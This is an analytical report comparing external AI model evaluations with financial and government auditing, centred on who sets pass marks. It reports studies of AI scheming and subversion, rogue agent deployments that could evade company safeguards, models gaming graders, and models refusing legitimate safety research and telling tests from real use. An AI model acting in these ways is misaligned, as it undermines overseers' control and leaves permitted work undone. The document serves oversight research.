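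| Understandability | Mixed. The wording is plain, but the point at which a model crosses is not. | Poor for most readers, who cannot tell what a score implies. | Partial. An explained conclusion is easier to follow, but the pass mark may still be missing. |

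## Who decides what counts as passing in today's evaluations?

Reaching a verdict and using it involves four jobs: writing the criteria, measuring the subject, judging the measurement against the criteria, and acting on the result. A financial audit divides these jobs among several parties. In the example of the overvalued stock, the IASB wrote the rule, the company valued its goods, and the auditor judged the value too high. The directors could then correct the accounts or publish them with a critical opinion attached, in which case a lender might refuse to lend.

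One party can safely both measure and judge. An auditor does both in a direct engagement, but the criteria usually still come from elsewhere, and another auditor could apply them to the same goods. AI evaluators sometimes check a developer's existing claims, and sometimes run their own tests and report their own conclusions. In both cases, they soon need criteria that nobody has written, and they usually supply some themselves.

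### Checking the developer's own claims

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In the first report, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review alongside an internal one. For its review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The arrangement resembles an attestation engagement, because the developer does most of the measuring.

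In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so the result would have been the same whether they all put the chance at 49% or at zero.

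Five participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. This part of the review worked much like an audit because anyone with the responses could count them, which left little to argue about. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and prepared a second version of its review without the objection.

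METR wrote its own marking scheme to judge whether the risk was "very low", because counting could not settle that. It marked each major claim on how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. A "significant issue" creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the report's key conclusion. A "critical issue" is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion.

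METR agreed with the main claim in Anthropic's report, although it found significant issues in the reasoning and thought the report's evidence was inadequate. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the model had by then been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of science. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the same issues critical if the answers had not reassured it.

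Auditors also accept figures based on evidence that the client did not supply, but a rule determines what those figures should be. METR had no rule for how small a probability counts as "very low", or for whether a claim that is probably true but poorly supported should pass. Another evaluator could reasonably have failed the report for its weak evidence alone. The evidence from months of public use also became available only after the release, so an evaluator advising on the release would not have had it.

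Anthropic was free to act on the review or ignore it. Because the review process was still a pilot, the company had a general veto over publication as well as the right to redact sensitive information. It used neither, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

By November, METR and Anthropic were closer to the positions of auditor and client. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was now judging the models against a criterion it had not written itself, although the client had written it. The finding did not settle what Anthropic should do about a model that has only "plausibly" crossed a threshold.

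Readers would struggle to settle the question themselves. METR published a companion study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence that it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it, so a second evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

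### Claims that the evaluator proposes

An evaluator can also influence which claims a developer has to defend. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend while hiding those intentions or abilities. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026), it set out what it thought outsiders should check. A competent schemer might show nothing suspicious by the end of training, so Apollo wanted evaluators to look at earlier stages too. They could test intermediate versions of the model, inspect the training data, or review how the developer responded to each warning sign. Apollo's examples of claims outsiders could verify included the claim that no intermediate version had gamed its training in pursuit of a seriously misaligned goal.

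Four months later, OpenAI agreed to a pilot along these lines. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. In slightly plainer words, they are:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including simulated attacks, do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use of them.
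- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) defines subversion as undermining the measures that keep a model or its successors aligned and under control. OpenAI accepted the claims, but they closely follow the programme Apollo had been promoting. Apollo has therefore helped decide what a developer must be able to claim about its models, and it will now judge whether OpenAI can make those claims.

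This is still better than asking whether a model is "safe", because evidence can count against a particular claim. One confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use, provided that Apollo and OpenAI agree on what an attempt is. The other claims need a pass mark. Suppose 30 of 100,000 training tasks rewarded a model for deceiving the software that graded it. One evaluator could say that training had encouraged subversion, and another that 0.03% of tasks was too few to matter. They could also disagree about whether incriminating reasoning was "detectable" if monitors caught it in 95 of 100 planted cases. The claim about testing depends on how strong the tests were, since weak testers also find nothing.

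When a developer sees bad behaviour during training, it may add new data or repair the task that caused it. Each change can be reasonable, but a long series of them may remove only the visible signs of the behaviour. Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable, and it expects a scientific consensus to develop only after developers start to disclose what they did. The pilot could therefore produce some of the evidence for a future pass mark, but Apollo has to reach its verdicts before that consensus exists.

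### Designing the test and giving the verdict

Evaluators have even more discretion when they start with their own question. In November 2025, OpenAI described its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to make a claim or assessment about a particular ability. This is close to a direct engagement, except that the evaluator also has to find the criteria.

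METR published its most ambitious assessment of this sort, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

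It organised the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the companies' safeguards). METR judged that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that they lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust, meaning hard for the companies to detect and shut down.

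The report's executive summary cites no outside standard for this judgement. METR supplied the framework, and the verdict depends on how METR interprets "plausibly", "small" and "highly robust". A company director could read the sentence as reassurance that humans would win any contest with the agents, and a regulator as evidence that four leading developers could not rule out losing control of some of their own software. METR did not say which reading amounted to a pass. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

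The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, and they could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced some of its decisions.

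A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers in all the same ways, but it has the same shortage of criteria. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, has tested models for the British government since 2023. About a year into that work, AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too immature for evaluators to certify a model as safe. It hoped eventually to attach a set of tests to each capability threshold and to define in advance which results would put a model above it. That would be a pass mark in the ordinary sense. AISI also thought governments should have a significant role in setting these thresholds.

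A later AISI evaluation shows how the institute reports results in the meantime. It looked for signs that AI models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. Its central finding was that it had confirmed no instances of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they called inappropriate or concerning, such as work that would reduce models' autonomy.

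The sabotage finding is easy to interpret without a pass mark, because zero confirmed cases would satisfy any limit. The refusals are harder to interpret. Some people would say that a model that openly declines has behaved better than one that secretly does poor work, while others would say that developers cannot rely on a model that won't help make its successors controllable. No accepted standard specifies how many refusals are too many, so AISI could report them but had nothing to measure them against. Both Claude models could also distinguish the tests from real use when asked, which makes the sabotage result a little less reassuring.

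### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

After OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside testers asked for access to developers' internal work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught such an incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'.

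Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates their behaviour. The arrangements differ a good deal.

| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Publication and redaction |
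|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | The four claims about subversion | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
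| OpenAI with METR | Intermediate versions of a model, plus records of its training, testing and monitoring | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of its monitors planned | OpenAI's common protocol covers publication and disclosure periods. |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. OpenAI may request redactions. |
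| OpenAI with Goodfire | Researchers using Goodfire's platform to analyse the insides of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous. Dmytro Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes the company as saying that it encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, but it may not reveal the redacted content. For the November assessment of Anthropic's research, by contrast, the company could redact any non-public information.

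Other evaluators had less freedom. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation which found that OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated for control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*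 says that METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments either.

Apollo's conversations with employees are also restricted. It can speak freely only with people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An auditor would also want corroboration, since one employee's remark is weak evidence, but here the organisation under assessment decides whether to provide it.

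Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. The last point is accurate, so OpenAI currently writes many of the working rules itself. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for developers to fix problems before publication.

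Access also determines which criteria an evaluator can apply. METR may choose its own priorities and follow unexpected leads, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests. If it found that a test for deception missed half of the deceptive answers in a sample, it would have to decide whether catching the other half was good enough. Goodfire's work is further from an audit, because OpenAI's researchers are the main readers and will use the findings to improve safety. The IAASB would probably call that consulting, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

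### What would count as failure, and who must act

The published terms for these arrangements do not specify any result that would count as failure for a model or a developer. Apollo's four claims come closest, since Apollo could find one of them false, but the terms do not commit OpenAI to stop a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model if that happens.

Transluce has the clearest route to someone with authority. It can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including any problems in internal models, which Transluce can't disclose to the public. The escalation process covers the conditions of the assessment, but the terms do not say whose view prevails if Transluce and OpenAI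 agree on the facts and disagree about how serious they are.

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. It also recommended that every assessment cover how developers monitor their internal agents, how they restrict those agents' permissions, and whether the models are aligned. An agreed list of subjects would make assessments easier to compare, but evaluators would still need to know how much monitoring is enough.

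A developer's own framework can require stronger protections once a model crosses a threshold, but the developer decides whether the model has crossed it. When METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold, it gave the public a reason to ask questions and Anthropic a reason to reconsider, but it could not make the finding binding.

The table shows who does each of the four jobs. "By choice" means the evaluator's verdict alone does not require the developer to do anything.

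| Case | Writes the criteria | Measures | Judges | Acts on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the overvalued stock | The IASB | The company | The auditor | The directors, then lenders and investors |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Anthropic (the claims) and METR (the marking scheme) | Mostly Anthropic, with some tests by METR | Anthropic, then METR | Anthropic, by choice |
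| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report | Anthropic (the threshold) | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, then METR | Anthropic, by choice |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR | METR, with information from four developers | METR | Each developer, by choice |
| AISI's tests for research sabotage | AISI | AISI | AISI | The developer, by choice |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic (its thresholds) and METR | Anthropic and METR | METR | Anthropic, by choice |
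| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo and OpenAI | Apollo, partly from OpenAI's records | Apollo | OpenAI, by choice |
| METR's assessment at OpenAI | METR, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | METR, partly from OpenAI's records | METR | OpenAI, by choice |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Transluce, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Transluce, partly from OpenAI's tests | Transluce | OpenAI, by choice, after its board committee sees the full findings |
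| Goodfire's work at OpenAI | Goodfire and OpenAI | Goodfire | Goodfire and OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's researchers, by choice |

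## Does the ethics code cover an evaluator who sets the pass mark?

IESBA's code binds accountants, but AI evaluators, who are not accountants, can choose to follow it. The IAASB lets competent non-accountants claim compliance with its assurance standard if they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants. It is less clear how the code would apply to an evaluator who also sets the pass mark. The closest equivalent in ordinary assurance work is a direct engagement.

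### When auditors do their own measuring

If the audit of the overvalued stock were a direct engagement, the auditor would value the goods and publish the figure. The IAASB concedes in an appendix to its framework that such an auditor is "not independent of the subject matter information", because the auditor prepared it.

The IAASB still counts a direct engagement as assurance, even though the auditor makes the measurements, for two reasons. The auditor remains independent of the goods, the company, the readers and whoever commissioned the job, and tests the measurements as thoroughly as if someone else had made them. In the IAASB's example of a greenhouse gas emissions statement, a person who merely compiled the statement would accept the readings from the company's monitoring devices. An auditor in a direct engagement would, where it mattered, calibrate the devices or test their calibration.

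Auditors can calibrate a measuring device by testing it against a known value. If the device reads 105 when the reference gas contains 100 units, its reading is 5% too high. AI evaluators can check much of their own work similarly, for example by marking a sample of answers by hand to see whether the grading software gets them right. But they have no known value to check the pass mark against. An evaluator who wonders whether 50% was the right mark can ask what other people think, or wait for evidence of how models with such scores behave in use.

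The IAASB names five roles in an assurance engagement: the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the auditor and the users. The auditor may also measure the subject, but may not take any of the other three roles. The list has no role for whoever writes the criteria, so it does not settle whether the auditor may write them.

The IAASB's closest guidance on this question is paragraph A56 of ISAE 3000, which covers who selected the criteria and the scope for bias in applying them. Auditors weigh this when accepting work, but the paragraph does not forbid them to choose the criteria themselves. It also addresses bias at the wrong stage for a pass mark. Applying a mark of 50% to a score of 42% takes no judgement, so any bias would have entered earlier, when someone decided on 50%.

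ISAE 3000 also gives less guidance to evaluators who run their own tests. The IAASB wrote the standard's detailed requirements for attestation engagements, and says only that auditors may adapt and supplement them for direct engagements.

### The threats in writing a pass mark

Suppose an evaluator announces in March that a model is too dangerous to release if it solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. In May, criminals break into several hospitals with the help of an older model that had scored only 35%. In June, the evaluator has to judge a new model. If the evaluator now thinks 50% was too lenient, it has to admit that its March decision was wrong and that other models it has passed may need to be reassessed. Someone who had no part in the March decision would find it easier to say that the decision was wrong.

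An evaluator who sets the pass mark faces a self-review threat under IESBA's general definition, but the more specific rules fit less well. In the edition that ACCA reproduces, the self-review rule for assurance work other than audits and reviews covers firms that helped prepare the information they later report on. Its examples are forecasts, valuations and computer systems. The rule applies only to attestation engagements, and extending it to direct engagements would make little sense because the auditor always prepares the information in those.

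IESBA's warning about technology is a closer match. A self-review threat may arise when accountants use a tool designed with their own firm's knowledge, expertise or judgement. Grading software with the evaluator's own pass mark built in would be such a tool. An evaluator following the code should therefore recognise the threat, although no rule addresses it by name.

Setting the pass mark also creates a self-interest threat. IESBA gives the example of an accountant who discovers a significant error in their own firm's earlier work. The evaluator in June is in that position and has a reputational reason to keep quiet.

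According to IESBA, a fee that the client negotiates and pays always creates a self-interest threat and may also create an intimidation threat. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even when the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. The concern about access also applies to unpaid evaluators such as METR and Transluce, because they need it too.

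An evaluator already needs fees or access, and setting the pass mark gives that need far more room to affect the verdict. In the stock case, an auditor who wanted to please the directors could perhaps stretch the estimate to 870,000, but not to 1,000,000. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer could set the pass mark anywhere if there were no rule for it.

Advocacy is a less obvious threat. IESBA's examples mostly concern accountants who promote a client, such as by lobbying for legislation on its behalf, but the definition also covers promoting the position of one's own employer. An organisation that had campaigned for a particular threshold might be slow to conclude that the threshold was useless. Apollo, for example, will judge OpenAI against claims that closely follow a programme Apollo promoted. The code would require an accountant in Apollo's place to consider whether they had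 lost their objectivity, though the overlap is no evidence that Apollo has.

Writing a pass mark can create a familiarity threat indirectly, because an evaluator often needs the developer's help to write a sensible one. The developer knows most about how people use the model and how its safeguards work. After months in the developer's offices, the evaluator may start to share its sense of what is normal. IESBA also warns about long association with the subject matter. An evaluator who has seen many models behave alarmingly may react less strongly than a newcomer would.

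Intimidation is also harder to resist without a rule. A junior auditor can answer an experienced finance director by pointing to the rule in IAS 2. An evaluator who tells a developer's chief scientist that 45% is too dangerous has no such rule to cite, and the scientist may sincerely reply that the evaluator does not understand how hard real attacks are.

An evaluator can face all of these threats at once if it set the pass mark, campaigned for it, needs the developer's goodwill and knows less about the model than the developer does. IESBA tells accountants to consider the combined effect of such threats.

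The code also bans accountants from taking over management's responsibilities, which IESBA says include setting a client's policies. If a developer promised to release every model that passed, an evaluator who set the pass mark would come close to setting the developer's release policy. The code's usual solution is for the accountant to advise and the managers to decide. This works for stock because the accounting standard limits what the directors can decide. With a pass mark, it would let the developer choose, and the developer has the most to gain from a lenient mark. The criteria would then be less neutral, even though the evaluator would look more independent.

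### Why the code might still work

Shea Brown (2026) defends the comparison with financial auditing in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. He founded BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems under ISAE 3000, so he has relevant experience but also a commercial interest in the conclusion. He argues that the logic of an audit depends on the relationship between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion, whatever is being audited. A vendor says its system is safe, an outsider examines the evidence, and readers can give the outsider's opinion more weight because professional rules govern how the outsider works.

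On this view, the lack of an accounting standard for AI is a practical difficulty that doesn't justify designing a new profession. Besides established criteria, the IAASB accepts criteria from scholarly journals, companies that sell them and informal groups. It also accepts criteria written for a single engagement, and Brown says most criteria in AI auditing are of this last kind.

Auditors can make such criteria more suitable by replacing vague claims with precise ones. Brown notes that an auditor can check whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance, but nobody can audit the claim that the system is "fair". Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the system selects 30 of 100 women and 33 of 100 men. The 3-point difference is within the tolerance, and any auditor with the same records would agree.

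Brown's main evidence comes from the independent audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. The European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000, which BABL AI had lobbied for. According to Brown, auditors coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had followed its own policies, but struggled to assess how the platforms' algorithms behaved because there were hardly any criteria for doing so. Each firm worked from the law and its own view of what was sufficient. Brown blames the failure to develop criteria, not the assurance framework.

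Brundage and colleagues give a more direct reason for letting auditors write the criteria, which is that developers would otherwise do it. Their proposal for auditing AI companies has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, although not every author endorses every claim. They want auditors to be free to choose their own measurements, elicitation methods and criteria for success or failure. An auditor who can only validate the company's chosen approach may miss the most serious risks, and the company can keep its commitments in form but not in substance.

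A developer might pick tasks on which its model does badly, then ask an evaluator to confirm that the model solves fewer than half of them. Even if the evaluator ran the test independently and perfectly and reported the true score, the public would learn nothing useful, because the developer chose what to measure. An evaluator that insists on writing the criteria may therefore be protecting its independence.

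Brundage and colleagues want limits on this freedom. They call for predefined criteria and for independent bodies to oversee the auditors. They acknowledge that there is not yet a universally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for auditing these systems.

 

A more persuasive argument for the code is that it never depended on finding errors. An auditor who owns shares in a client has to sell them or give up the job, even if every opinion so far has been correct. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer can follow the same rule without anyone knowing where the pass mark should be. Brundage and colleagues make a similar proposal, which would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly and require disclosure from everyone else involved.

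### Why it might fail

The argument that the code does not cover such an evaluator starts with the definition of a misstatement. A misstatement can be an accident, a deliberate falsehood or an omission, but it is always a departure from criteria.

The IAASB uses "misstatement" to define several other terms. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor reduces the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about materially misstated information, and professional scepticism includes staying alert to signs of a misstatement. Without criteria there can be no misstatement, so an auditor who promises reasonable assurance has not said what error the work is supposed to catch.

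An evaluator can restore the definition of a misstatement by writing criteria, but the definition then means much less, because a misstatement becomes a difference between the evaluator's report and the evaluator's own criteria. An evaluator who wrote the criteria after seeing the score is unlikely to have broken them.

IESBA's definitions of the threats have a similar weakness. A self-interest threat is the danger that an interest will "inappropriately" influence someone's judgement, and familiarity can make an accountant "too sympathetic". Both phrases compare the accountant's judgement with the one he or she should have made. In a financial audit, accounting rules determine much of what that judgement should have been. For a pass mark, the comparison is with the mark the same evaluator would have chosen with no interests, friendships or earlier opinions to defend. That comparison is coherent,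 but nobody can observe the mark it depends on, and even the evaluator may not know what it would have been.

The reasonable and informed third party cannot fill this gap. Such a person could easily say that an evaluator should not own shares in a developer, but would struggle to judge whether the evaluator properly reconsidered its 50% mark after the hospital attacks. A third party who would have chosen 30% may think the evaluator was defending its past work, while one who would have chosen 60% may admire its consistency.

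IESBA has recognised part of this problem in new rules on outside experts, which start to take effect on 15 December 2026. Accountants who rely on an expert should consider whether technical standards cover the expert's work, and whether two or more parties doing the same work would be likely to get materially different results. AI evaluation would do badly on both counts. IESBA adds that an emerging field may have no professional standards, in which case the expert's experience in a similar field may help to show competence. But two competent experts can still choose different pass marks.

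Brown's defence also relies on criteria. When he explains what makes an audit credible, he describes a professional who applies "agreed-upon criteria" to the evidence. An independent person with a claim and some evidence still needs a way to get from the evidence to an opinion. In the hiring example, the auditor could calculate the 3-point difference, but somebody else had to decide that 5 points was tolerable.

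### A model that solves 84 of 200 tasks

A numerical example shows where each side is right. An evaluator gives a model 200 dangerous tasks, and it solves 84 of them, or 42%. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is:

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

The score is therefore 42%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points.

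Suppose first that everyone agreed before the test that a score of 50% or more would be unacceptable. The model passes, since its score is more than two standard errors below the mark. Now suppose that the evaluator wanted to please the developer and misreported the score. A second team repeats the test with the same method and a fresh sample of 200 tasks, and the model solves 120, or 60%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4.9 points, so the gap is:

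18 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 3.7 standard errors

A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand pairs of tests. It does not prove dishonesty, because the first team might have made an innocent mistake. But it shows that something went wrong and probably changed the verdict, so an investigator would know where to look.

Suppose that the evaluator reported the score honestly but chose the pass mark afterwards. The model scored about 42% on a test where lower is better, so it fails if the mark is 40% and passes if it is 50%. A second team that repeated the test would get about the same score, which would confirm the report but not show why the evaluator chose one mark over the other.

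| When the mark was set | Reported score | Score on a rerun | Mark | Verdict | What the rerun reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 42% | About 42% | 50% | Pass | The score holds up. |
| Before the test | 42% | 60% | 50% | Pass | The score is probably wrong, and the model should probably have failed. |
| After the test | 42% | About 42% | 40% | Fail | The score holds up, but the choice of mark remains unexplained. |
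| After the test | 42% | About 42% | 50% | Pass | The score holds up, but the choice of mark remains unexplained. |

When a second team reruns an evaluation, a different score reveals an error only if both teams used the same method. If the first team allowed one attempt per task and the second allowed ten, scores of 42% and 60% could both be correct. The criteria therefore have to specify the method as well as the pass mark.

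They also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. The true success rate in this example is probably between about 35% and 49%. With a mark of 45%, the model passes if only its score has to be below the mark, but fails if the whole range does. An evaluator who announced the mark in advance, but not which of these rules applies, could still choose the verdict later.

Setting the pass mark before the test makes it harder to fit the verdict to the result, but the mark may still be too lenient. For example, if the developer's previous model scored 38%, an evaluator could guess that a mark of 50% would probably let the next one through.

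A long series of evaluations could reveal bias that no single evaluation would show. Suppose evaluators who depend on developers for fees set pass marks that 18 of 20 models meet, while evaluators with no such ties pass 10 of 20 similar models. The difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, and readers would have good reason to suspect the fees. They still could not tell which of the 18 verdicts were wrong. Evaluators have also not yet published enough comparable verdicts for such a study.

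### What the code can and cannot govern

The code can govern an evaluator's interests and relationships. IESBA's ban on fees that depend on the result of an assurance engagement would make sense unchanged for AI evaluators. The code can also govern honesty about facts. An evaluator who reported 42% after measuring 60% would violate the principle of integrity, and so would one who chose a pass mark in June and claimed to have chosen it in March.

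Evaluators would also have to disclose the limits of their work. IESBA requires accountants to explain these limits to clients or other users where appropriate, and the IAASB expects auditors to record their significant judgements and reasons well enough for an experienced outsider to understand them. A useful record of a pass mark would include who proposed it, what scores they had already seen and which alternatives they rejected. Readers could then give less weight to a mark set after the results were known.

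The ethics code cannot determine where an evaluator should set the pass mark, and it gives little guidance when two honest evaluators disagree. Suppose neither has any tie to the developer, both measure 42% on a test where a higher score is worse, and both record their reasons carefully. Without breaking any rule, one can set the mark at 40% and fail the model, and the other can set it at 50% and pass it. If the developer can choose which of them to hire, it can choose its verdict without corrupting anyone.

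An evaluator could avoid the problem by giving no verdict. In what the IAASB calls an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. This does not count as assurance, and the report should not use words such as "audit" in a way that suggests it does. An evaluator working this way would describe the method and report that the model solved 84 of 200 tasks. The code would cover almost everything in that report, but a government deciding whether the model was too dangerous to release would have to set the pass mark itself.

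## How do other assessors work when they write their own criteria?

Government auditors have long had to write criteria for their own work. Suppose the law requires a ministry to answer complaints promptly but sets no deadline. An auditor checking whether the ministry complies must first decide what "promptly" means, and the ministry may disagree. Professional rules allow auditors to set such criteria, but with conditions on how they choose them and whom they consult.

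### Where government auditors find criteria

This work is called performance audit. INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, defines it in *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019) as an independent examination of whether government activities follow the principles of economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Roughly, these mean keeping costs down, getting the most from the money and achieving the intended results. These principles are too general for an auditor to reach a verdict from them alone, so INTOSAI expects auditors to interpret them for each subject, and expects the criteria to vary between audits.

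The binding international rules are in ISSAI 3000, INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Standard* (2019). American government auditors follow the Yellow Book (GAGAS), written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. The latest edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. Both rulebooks require the auditor to find suitable criteria, but neither requires those criteria to be written by someone else.

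Auditors usually look first to the legislature for criteria. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* says that legislatures generally establish a programme's purpose when they authorise it, and that officials sometimes set more detailed goals. Auditors may use both as criteria. IDI's *Performance Audit Handbook* (2025), a guide to ISSAI 3000 from INTOSAI's training arm, adds technical standards, contracts, expert opinion, earlier performance and the results of similar organisations. It also warns auditors not to assume that an organisation that meets its own goals is performing well, because it may have set them low in order to meet them. The same warning could apply to the thresholds AI developers set for themselves.

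Auditors have to check criteria from some sources more than others. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *4043 Audit Criteria*, auditors who take a criterion from a law need only check that it relates directly to the audit's objective. If they take it from a department's internal guidelines, they have to validate it through research. Criteria that they design for one audit need the most work. The office has tested many criteria over the years, but it tells its auditors that past use alone does not make a criterion authoritative.

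When no suitable criteria exist, IDI advises auditors to adapt existing work before writing their own. They can draw on criteria from similar audits, measures that experts use in published research, or comparable practice abroad. If they rely on expert opinion, they should be able to defend how they chose the experts, including the mix of views and any conflicts of interest. They then usually validate the new criteria with independent experts who broadly represent the field.

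An AI evaluator could do most of this now, without a new law. It might base a pass mark on how often trained biologists complete the same tasks, then ask a panel to criticise the mark before any testing. Finding the panel would be harder, because few people know enough about both biological weapons and AI models, and some of them work for developers or evaluators. Panel members may also disagree about the mark, and INTOSAI warns that audit reports risk losing authority when experts challenge their conclusions.

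### Telling the audited body, and telling everyone else

Under ISSAI 3000, auditors must discuss the criteria with the body they are auditing. INTOSAI wants this done during planning or, at the latest, while the audit is under way. The audited body may know a reason a criterion would be unfair, and it is more likely to accept findings if it understood the criteria beforehand. But the auditor makes the final decision. If the two sides cannot agree, IDI suggests bringing in outside experts, and allows the auditors to keep their criteria if they explain why in the report.

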